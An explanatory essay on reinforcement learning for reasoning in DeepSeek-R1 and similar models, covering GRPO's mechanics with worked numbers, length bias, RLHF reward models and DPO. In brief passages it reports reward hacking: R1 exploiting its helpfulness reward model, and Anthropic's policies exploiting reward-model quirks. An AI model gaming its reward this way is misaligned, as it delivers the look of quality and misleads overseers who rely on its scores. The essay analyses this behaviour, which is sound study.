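# Reinforcement learning for reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-style models: does it serve alignment or capability?

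## The question and the terms it uses

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released in January 2025. It reasons at length in writing before answering, and DeepSeek designed it for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where this helps. R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download and run it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from the platform Hugging Face by September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the company's paper. In the same article, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, says that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

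In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two stages of this training. The score depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct in the first stage, and also on whether the response is helpful and harmless in the second.

Writers disagree about what to call these stages. Some call all of it "alignment", the usual word for making a model behave as people want. *DREAM-R* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models faster, credits "alignment" with R1's gains on multi-step reasoning, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) discusses reinforcement learning for reasoning under the heading "Reinforcement Learning for Alignment". Others call all of it reasoning training. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes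 reinforcement learning as the way R1 learned to improve its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1*, a reference page from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute, labels the earlier stage "RL for Reasoning" and the later one "RL for Alignment".

The choice of label can mislead buyers and regulators. Someone who reads that R1 went through two rounds of alignment may wrongly assume that DeepSeek worked on its safety twice, while someone who reads that R1 is purely a product of reasoning training may wrongly assume that nobody worked on its safety at all.

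### How a model like R1 learns

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. A base model learns a great deal this way, including mathematics and programming, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style, since either could follow on a web page. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that next-token prediction puts statistical probability ahead of factual correctness or safety.

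In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make such responses more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples, so the result depends a good deal on their quality. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written solutions are often poor examples for teaching reasoning because they leave out the steps of checking and reconsidering.

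Reinforcement learning needs no example response. It repeats three steps:

1. Sample: the model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. Score: a rule, or another model, gives each response a number, the reward.
3. Adjust: the training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem whose answer is 12. The model writes sixteen responses, the number DeepSeek used for each question, and five of them end in 12. Those five receive a reward of 1 and the other eleven receive 0. Training then makes the model more likely to write whatever it wrote on the way to the five correct answers, without showing it a solution. DeepSeek's algorithm for this adjustment, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the responses in each group of sixteen.

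A verifiable reward is a score that a rule computes, by matching a known answer or running software tests. Reasoning reinforcement here means reinforcement learning that uses verifiable rewards to favour correct answers reached through written reasoning. Preference training steers a model towards responses that people, or models standing in for them, rate as better or safer. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict those ratings.

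The training method is largely the same in both cases, which helps explain the confusion over names. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) lists training on verifiable rewards among "alignment methods" and observes that modern pipelines differ mainly in how they obtain the rewards and carry out the optimization. This is a fair description of the procedure but a poor guide to its purpose, because the procedure strengthens whatever scores well.

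The written reasoning is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates its use with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace immediately answers "a sugar cube" and then has to explain away sugar being white. A reasoning model uses its trace to go through the clues, propose a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and compare them before it settles on the coffee bean.

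### The order of R1's training

DeepSeek alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper names three checkpoints, or saved versions, between the base model and R1.

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable reasoning traces, written in a conversational first person, turned the base model into Dev1.
2. Reasoning reinforcement, with an extra reward for keeping each trace in one language, turned Dev1 into Dev2.
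3. Supervised fine-tuning of the base model afresh, on about 800,000 samples (roughly 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing, factual questions and translation), produced Dev3.
4. Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards, verifiable ones for reasoning tasks and reward models' scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, turned Dev3 into R1.

The third stage builds on the second through its training data, although it seems to discard the second stage's work. DeepSeek had the model from the reasoning reinforcement stage write many solutions to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and used them as the reasoning examples that Dev3 learned to imitate.

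DeepSeek trained R1-Zero separately from this sequence, using reinforcement learning for reasoning on the same base model, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand and no reward models. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek collected its correct and reasonably legible solutions, and human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote them into the readable traces used in the first stage of R1's training.

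Descriptions of "R1" often describe R1-Zero instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes "alignment via human preferences" from "capability enhancement via verifiable rewards" and places R1 in the second category, as proof that rule-based rewards can produce sophisticated reasoning without human preference data. That proof comes from R1-Zero, whereas R1's training began with traces that people had helped rewrite for readability and ended with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

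The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 was also trained in four stages: fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, reinforcement learning for reasoning, a stage that merged its "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes, and general reinforcement learning. The question about R1's stages therefore applies to other models trained this way.

### Capability, alignment and the ground between them

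The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Solving a competition mathematics problem is an example. The glossary defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. For example, a model shows alignment when it could write workable instructions for making explosives but declines to do so for a stranger. People usually call this part of alignment "safety".

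The glossary adds that these intentions and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Whether a training step "aligns" a model therefore depends on whose intentions and values are meant, since these groups want different things. A model that served the intentions of the stranger who asks about explosives would be aligned with that user but with almost no one else.

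The glossary's definition of alignment concerns how a model uses the abilities it already has. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is a sign of misalignment if the model can solve the problem but answers wrongly because the user seems to hope for that answer, and a sign of weakness if the model cannot solve it. The word could also be used more broadly. People who give a model a mathematics problem want the right answer, so training that makes right answers more frequent could itself be called alignment. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the word in roughly this way when it describes such training as "aligning model outputs with automatically verifiable answers". But all training brings outputs closer to some target, so the broader use would make all training alignment and lose the distinction from capability.

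Even so, some tasks, such as following instructions, fall between alignment and capability. If a user asks for a summary in exactly three sentences and receives five, the model may have lost count, or it may have had a stronger tendency to be thorough than to do as asked. The output looks the same in both cases. Srivastava and Aggarwal list failures to follow complex instructions among the symptoms of poor alignment, but a little later they refer to "instruction-following capabilities". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that adding reasoning traces to non-reasoning examples made the model interpret requests more precisely, including constraints on format, which suggests that better reasoning can help a model follow instructions.

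Writing well is similar. A good short story takes skill, and DeepSeek refers to "advanced writing capabilities". But no rule can check a story the way it checks a sum, so the standard is what readers prefer. DeepSeek's paper therefore lists writing among the tasks for which a reliable reward is hard to build. *Writing-Zero* (2025) tries to extend the methods of verifiable-reward training to writing and other tasks without checkable answers, so the type of reward doesn't reliably indicate the type of task. When a paper claims that a training stage improved "alignment", it helps to check whether the evidence concerns harmful requests, instruction following or prose style, since these are quite different findings.

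### Three senses of "serves"

The verb causes as much trouble as the nouns. To say that a training step serves capability, or serves alignment, can mean any of three things:

- the developer says that this is what the step is for;
- this is what the step's reward pays for;
- this is what the step changes in the model.

A reward's purpose, what it measures and its effect can differ, as one small component of R1's training shows. During reasoning reinforcement, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency. Its stated purpose was readability, since traces that switch between languages are hard to follow. The paper describes the reward as in line with human preferences and calls its effect "alignment". But the reward measures only the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the target language, so nonsense written entirely in English would get the full score when English is the target.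 DeepSeek's own experiments found that the reward made the model perform slightly worse. No single label covers this part of the "reasoning" stage, because it had an alignment purpose, used a score that a rule can compute by counting words, and slightly reduced capability.

It also shows the limits of the Vector Institute's labels, which capture only the main emphasis of each reinforcement stage. The stage labelled reasoning included a reward meant to please human readers, and the stage labelled alignment still rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic.

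Researchers at Google's DeepMind drew a similar distinction for AI systems in general. MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* summarises it as three "specifications": the ideal specification is what a system's creators have in mind, the design specification is the objective that training explicitly optimises, and the revealed specification is how the system actually performs. These closely match the three senses of "serves". However, outsiders know only what developers say they want, and a company may describe a training step in terms that suit its product.

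The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines goal misspecification as a failure in which the specified objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new data. In that case, the score used in training may have been sound, and the problem appears only in what the model does elsewhere. Training can also have side effects without either failure. For example, a reward for correct mathematics does not cover dangerous requests, yet it may still change how the model responds to them.

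Each sense requires different evidence. DeepSeek's paper states the purpose of most steps. It also gives the reward formulas, which are more exact than the surrounding prose, but a formula that contains a reward model is only as informative as the description of how that model was trained. Neither the stated purpose nor the formula can establish what a step changed. That requires measuring the model before and after the step, or training two models that differ only in that step and measuring both.

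## How reinforcement for reasoning works

R1-Zero is the clearest case of reinforcement for reasoning, because DeepSeek used no other training on the base model. DeepSeek used the same procedure, with additions, in the second and fourth stages of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure in enough detail to follow one training step from prompt to update.

### One training step

Each training step starts with 32 questions. DeepSeek's reasoning questions cover mathematics, coding, science and logic, and a program can check each answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

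Each question goes into a template, a short fixed text that surrounds it. The template describes a user who asks a question and an assistant who thinks before answering, with the reasoning between "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags. It has no instructions to check the work or try a second method. DeepSeek kept it this bare to see what the training would produce without hints.

The template can greatly affect how a base model performs before training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 competition mathematics questions and found that DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer without a template. Other models do worse with one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the family of base models used in most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's.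 Training that starts from 0.0% will show a large gain, but part of that gain only recovers performance lost to the template.

The model then writes 16 responses to each question, 512 in all. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the responses differ.

DeepSeek then scores each response by adding two rewards with equal weight. The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For mathematics, the model has to put its answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program can find it. The format reward is for putting the reasoning between the tags.

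Finally, the training algorithm updates the model. To save time, DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 responses at once, then split them into 16 batches of 512 and made one update from each. By the last update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses, and part of the formula below accounts for that difference.

### The formula

GRPO first turns the scores for one question into advantages. An advantage measures how much better or worse a response did than the others in its group:

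$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response number $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group (16), and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The update then changes the model so as to increase this quantity, the objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

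$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)},\qquad D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, which training adjusts.
- $q$ is a question and $o_i$ is one of the responses to it.
- $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the current model would write response $o_i$ to question $q$. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same probability for the model that actually wrote it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a reference model.
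- $\rho_i$ is how many times as likely the response has become since the model wrote it. It equals 1 before the first update.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the limits of the clip, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty $D_i$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions and sampled responses.

Without the clip and the penalty, the objective would be the average of $\rho_i A_i$. Training would raise this average by making responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

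The clip keeps the update from going too far based on one batch. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the objective gains nothing from making a good response more than 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it, or from pushing a bad response below 0.8 times its old probability. For the corresponding stage of R1's own training, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10. At that setting, a good response can become eleven times as likely before the clip takes effect, and the lower limit of −9 never applies because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek found that a low value cut off the learning signal from many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

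The penalty $D_i$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model. It is zero when both models give the response the same probability and positive otherwise. DeepSeek kept the penalty weak by setting $\beta$ to 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slows the drift but does not keep the model close to its starting point.

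GRPO is a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from a partly written response how much reward it will earn. DeepSeek argues that such predictions are especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. GRPO instead compares each response's score with the group's average, so it needs no second network. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it takes less computing power to run.

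### A worked example

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses to a question are correct, and all 16 use the tags properly. The format reward adds the same amount to every score, so subtracting the mean removes it. The accuracy rewards have a mean of 4/16 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

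The same calculation for other groups gives these values:

| Correct responses out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct response and strongly discourages a rare wrong one. When all 16 responses are right, or all 16 wrong, none did better than the rest, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. Reasoning reinforcement therefore needs questions that are moderately difficult for the model being trained, and it cannot start on a question the base model never solves. Liu and colleagues checked this for their base models by sampling eight answers per question (a measure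 called pass@8), and found that every model produced enough correct answers to learn from.

However, if all 16 responses are wrong but only some use the tags, the format reward still separates them, and the update favours the wrong answers that use the tags. *EFRame* (2025), a paper on improving GRPO, warns that any side reward determines the update in this way once the accuracy scores are equal. A reward for brevity, for example, could lead training to favour a wrong answer because it is short.

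The advantage also applies to the whole response. If a correct response contains a false start, a correction and a pointless aside, the update makes all three more likely. A habit such as double-checking becomes more common only because, over many questions, it appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones.

### What the reward leaves out

R1-Zero's reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct and whether the response uses the required tags. No term rewards length, honesty, kindness or refusal. A confident wrong answer, a refusal and an admission that the model can't solve the problem all score 0 for accuracy, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Flawed reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer gets the full accuracy score.

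The drift penalty doesn't fill these gaps, because it only keeps the model close to a reference model. That reference is the base model at first and later R1-Zero itself, and neither has had safety training. Judged by what it rewards, R1-Zero's training therefore serves capability almost entirely. The exception is the format reward, which DeepSeek justifies partly by saying that it makes the reasoning easier to inspect.

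For these tasks, DeepSeek chose not to use a reward model to grade either the reasoning or the quality of the whole response. Its main reason was reward hacking. Over a long run of reinforcement learning, a model tends to find responses that a reward model scores too highly, as R1 later did with its helpfulness reward model. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would also have required more computing power and complicated the training process.

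A rule is harder to exploit, but it is only as reliable as the answers and tests it uses. DeepSeek collected programming problems for R1 from competition websites that do not publish their tests, so it had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write candidate tests. DeepSeek discarded the tests that known correct programs failed, then selected from the rest those that known incorrect programs failed. An incorrect program that passed all the selected tests would still have earned the reward.

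*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, says that the main difficulty with human preferences is inferring what people want from inconsistent judgements, while with verifiable rewards it is finding the rare responses that score at all. The survey adds that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, and concludes that they complement preference training rather than replace it.

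### R1-Zero's training run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using about 5.3 million responses. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, excluding the base model, which cost far more.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

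Responses also grew steadily longer over the run. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

The word counts need careful interpretation because longer responses have more room for every word. On Liu and colleagues' 500 MATH questions, R1-Zero's responses were about eight times as long as the base model's. Reflective words may therefore have become no more frequent per page of reasoning, even though each response contained many more of them. The spike in "wait" also came close to when DeepSeek manually doubled the maximum response length, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, at step 8,200. DeepSeek reports that accuracy and length both jumped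 as a result, which fits poorly with its paper's statement that the growth in thinking time came "solely" from the model's own adaptation.

### Why the traces grew

If nothing in the reward favors length, the simplest explanation for longer responses is that a model gets more answers right if it writes out more steps, checks them and tries another approach when stuck. GRPO then reinforces whatever the correct responses have in common. This is DeepSeek's view. GRPO's design also allows responses to grow. DeepSeek notes that PPO usually includes a drift penalty for each token in the reward, which can discourage long responses, whereas GRPO adds the penalty separately.

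Liu and colleagues found a less flattering cause, which is that the common version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. If two of the wrong responses in the worked example, each with an advantage of −0.58, are 1,000 and 10,000 tokens long, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token of the shorter one. Correct responses also receive a stronger push per token when they are short, so training favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

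To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MATH questions with standard GRPO and with a corrected version they named Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Responses grew longer under both versions while rewards were rising, but only standard GRPO kept lengthening them after rewards began to level off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

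*RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently reached the same diagnosis. It found that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, as one would expect if the diluted penalty on wrong answers is responsible. Other groups had also seen outputs lengthen with PPO, but this doesn't rule out division by length as the cause. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five widely used open-source versions of PPO they inspected, although the algorithm's definition doesn't include it.

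It is less certain how far this explains R1-Zero. The formula in DeepSeek's paper, given above, treats each response as a whole and doesn't divide by length. However, the paper also discusses how the clip affects individual tokens, so the training code may have differed from the formula, and the formulas in DeepSeek's later papers do include the division.

Liu and colleagues also found that, between the base model and R1-Zero, the average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965 and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. The length bias favours short correct answers, so it can't easily explain why correct responses grew. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero also solves harder questions, which take longer. Still, it suggests that responses grew partly for a useful reason, with the bias adding further length, and that a long trace is poor evidence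 of careful reasoning when the answer is wrong.

### The "aha moment"

In the best-known passage of DeepSeek's paper, an intermediate version of R1-Zero is partway through an algebra problem when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and begins to re-examine its steps. DeepSeek presents this, along with the model's increasing use of the word "wait", as a distinct change in how the model reasoned. Many readers took it to mean that reinforcement learning had created self-reflection in a model that lacked it.

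Earlier critics had found reflection in other base models but had not tested the one used for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues tested it by searching its responses for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", then having another language model confirm that the passages were reflective. The base model already reflected fairly often, and its responses included "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking."

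DeepSeek's appendix helps explain why. According to DeepSeek, the base model's training text contained a good deal of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not include these deliberately. The base model therefore already showed some reflection before R1-Zero's training made it much more common.

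Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection makes R1-Zero's answers more accurate. They took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful. The model may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly, and Liu and colleagues allow that reflection could help it find new solutions during training. But seeing "wait, let me check" in a trace is not a good reason to think the answer is more likely to be right.

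Later evidence suggests that the habit is easy to encourage, even by accident. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the software company JetBrains trained in two versions, one that writes reasoning traces and one that answers directly. In an early reinforcement learning run, the direct version began to reason aloud in its answers, with phrases such as "But wait" and "let me check", even though its supervised fine-tuning examples had contained no reasoning traces. JetBrains did not want this, so it reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many such words. Near the end of training, the average mathematics response contained 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in the run without the penalty.

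### GRPO in 2026

GRPO is still widely used, though seldom in its original form. DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4, the model series it previewed in 2026, to train separate experts in different subjects before merging them into one model. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the current variants as GRPO with one or two terms changed. Many of the changes come from Dr. GRPO or DAPO, another variant published in 2025 and summarised in *Sparse but Critical* (2026).

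Many developers no longer divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. It multiplies advantages by about 4 when 1 or 15 of 16 responses are correct, but by only 2 when 8 are correct. Without it, the advantages in the worked example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

Averaging the loss over all the tokens in a batch, instead of within each response first, gives every token equal weight, so long wrong answers no longer receive a smaller penalty per token.

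Training programs now often discard groups in which every response earned the same reward. To make up for the discarded groups, JetBrains generates about 1.5 times as many responses as it needs. *VeriGate* (2026) instead proposes having a trained model score the individual reasoning steps when every response is wrong. This brings back a learned judge, but only where the rule cannot rank the responses.

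Setting the upper clip limit looser than the lower one lets the probability of a good token rise further than that of a bad token can fall. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that this lets unusual word choices become more likely and helps keep the model from settling too early on one way of answering.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses little or no drift penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that in preference training, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, whereas a rule that checks answers is accurate on any text. This argument covers only the quality of the reward. Removing the penalty also makes it easier for the model to drift from its earlier behaviour in ways the reward doesn't measure.

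Four recent models show how developers combine these changes: DeepSeek's V3.2 (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 (*Olmo 3*, 2025), the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5 (*GLM-5*, 2026), and JetBrains's Mellum 2.

| Part of the formula | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Olmo 3 | GLM-5 | Mellum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by standard deviation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Divides by each response's length | Yes | No | Yes | No |
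| Higher upper clip | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drift penalty | Varies by subject; weak or none for mathematics | None | None | None |

All four also correct for a problem that the original formula did not address. Developers use one program to generate responses quickly and another to train, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. The mismatch is worst in models that, like DeepSeek's, send each token through only some of their parts, since the two programs may send the same token through different parts. Mellum 2's training excludes any token for which the two probabilities differ too widely. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a related change, applying the ratio and the clip to whole responses instead of single tokens, because the reward is also for the whole response.

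The rewards have also changed since R1-Zero, whose reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning reward includes a length penalty. DeepSeek has also merged training on reasoning, tool use, and what it calls human alignment into a single GRPO stage. Rules score the reasoning and tool-use tasks, and a reward model scores more general requests against criteria written for each prompt.

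## How training on preferences and safety judgements works

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check whether an email is tactful or whether a chatbot should have refused a request. For such cases, developers collect judgements about which responses are better and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model can then score far more responses than people could read, and reinforcement learning uses these scores instead of scores from a rule-based check.

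The method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began with video games. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software agents to play Atari games by showing people two short clips of their play at a time and asking which looked better. The agents learned to play competitively without access to the game's score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. People compared the model's outputs, and their preferences supplied the reward for further training. The resulting model, InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit constraints in its instructions more reliably.

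### Comparing responses and fitting a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the usual procedure into three phases:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on good example responses gives the model a reasonable starting point.
2. The model writes pairs of responses to many prompts, people choose the one they prefer in each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
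3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

Comparisons are practical because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, OpenAI's labellers typically ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

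To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each response a score $r$ and predicts how often people will prefer response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.8</sup>) is 0.69, so the formula predicts that people will choose A 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%.

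Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score responses that nobody has compared.

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%. A high score therefore means only that the reward model rates a response above others to the same prompt, and all of them could be bad. A verifiable reward of 1 means that the answer matched the known correct one. GRPO can use both kinds of score because it subtracts the group's average from each score.

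The formula also reduces every quality of a response to one number, so whether an accurate but rude answer scores higher than a polite but mistaken one depends on how labellers happened to weigh accuracy against manners. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard method gives every pair of responses the same weight, however strong or weak the labeller's preference was.

Labellers also disagree with one another and with the people who hire them. In a 2022 Anthropic study, crowdworkers and the company's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic accepted this low agreement because it had picked workers for the quality of their writing and wanted varied data.

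Anthropic collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more* harmful of two responses. A reward model trained on only one dataset did worse than chance on the other, plausibly because helpfulness comparisons tend to favour doing what the user asks, while harmlessness comparisons often favour declining. A reward model trained on both datasets learned both. The preferences a reward model learns therefore depend heavily on which prompts the developer collects and what it tells the labellers to look for.

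### Training against the reward model

The third phase uses an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO, with the reward model supplying the scores. The quantity to maximise is the average score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(q,o)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The symbols are the same as in the GRPO formula, and $r(q,o)$ is the reward model's score for response $o$ to prompt $q$. In practice, developers often subtract the penalty from each response's score. Suppose the reward model gives a response 1.2, the response is now 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty is then 0.1 × log 7.4 ≈ 0.2, which lowers the response's score to 1.0.

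The reference is normally the model from the first phase, and developers leave it unchanged throughout. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty keeps the trained model close to text that the reward model can score accurately and prevents the trained model from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

Another experiment in Anthropic's study shows why reward models need this protection. The company split its comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained language models against the first reward model and scored the results with the second. The two reward models' scores agreed early on, but at high scores they diverged, with the first reward model's scores higher than the second's. Both had learned from the same kind of judgements, so the gap probably arose because training had exploited quirks of the first reward model. Larger reward models were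 more robust, but with any reward model, a rising score can stop being evidence of a better response.

The same study also examined whether preference training reduces ability. RLHF lowered the scores of Anthropic's smaller models on standard language benchmarks, but it raised the scores of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all of these benchmarks. The training rewarded preferred responses, so the higher benchmark scores were a side effect.

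### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO starts from a known solution to the formula above. For any reward, the model that best balances reward against drift is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

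This can be worked backwards. If a reward determines the best model, then a model also implies the reward for which it would be best:

$$r(q,o)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}+\beta\log Z(q)$$

$Z(q)$ is the rescaling factor. Calculating it would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. But the factor depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. The resulting prediction of people's choices depends only on the language model and the reference model, and DPO trains the language model directly to make that prediction accurate.

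At the start, the two models are the same, so both implied rewards are equal and the prediction for every pair is 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a prediction of 69%, as in the earlier example, requires a gap of 8 between the logarithms. For example, the preferred response could become 55 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one 55 times less likely. For a response of 400 tokens, that is a change of about 1% per token.

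DPO gives more weight to pairs that its implied rewards currently put in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate without this weighting. With it, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding short dialogues, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO also needs much less memory, because it keeps only the language model and the reference loaded, while RLHF with PPO also loads the reward model and PPO's second network.

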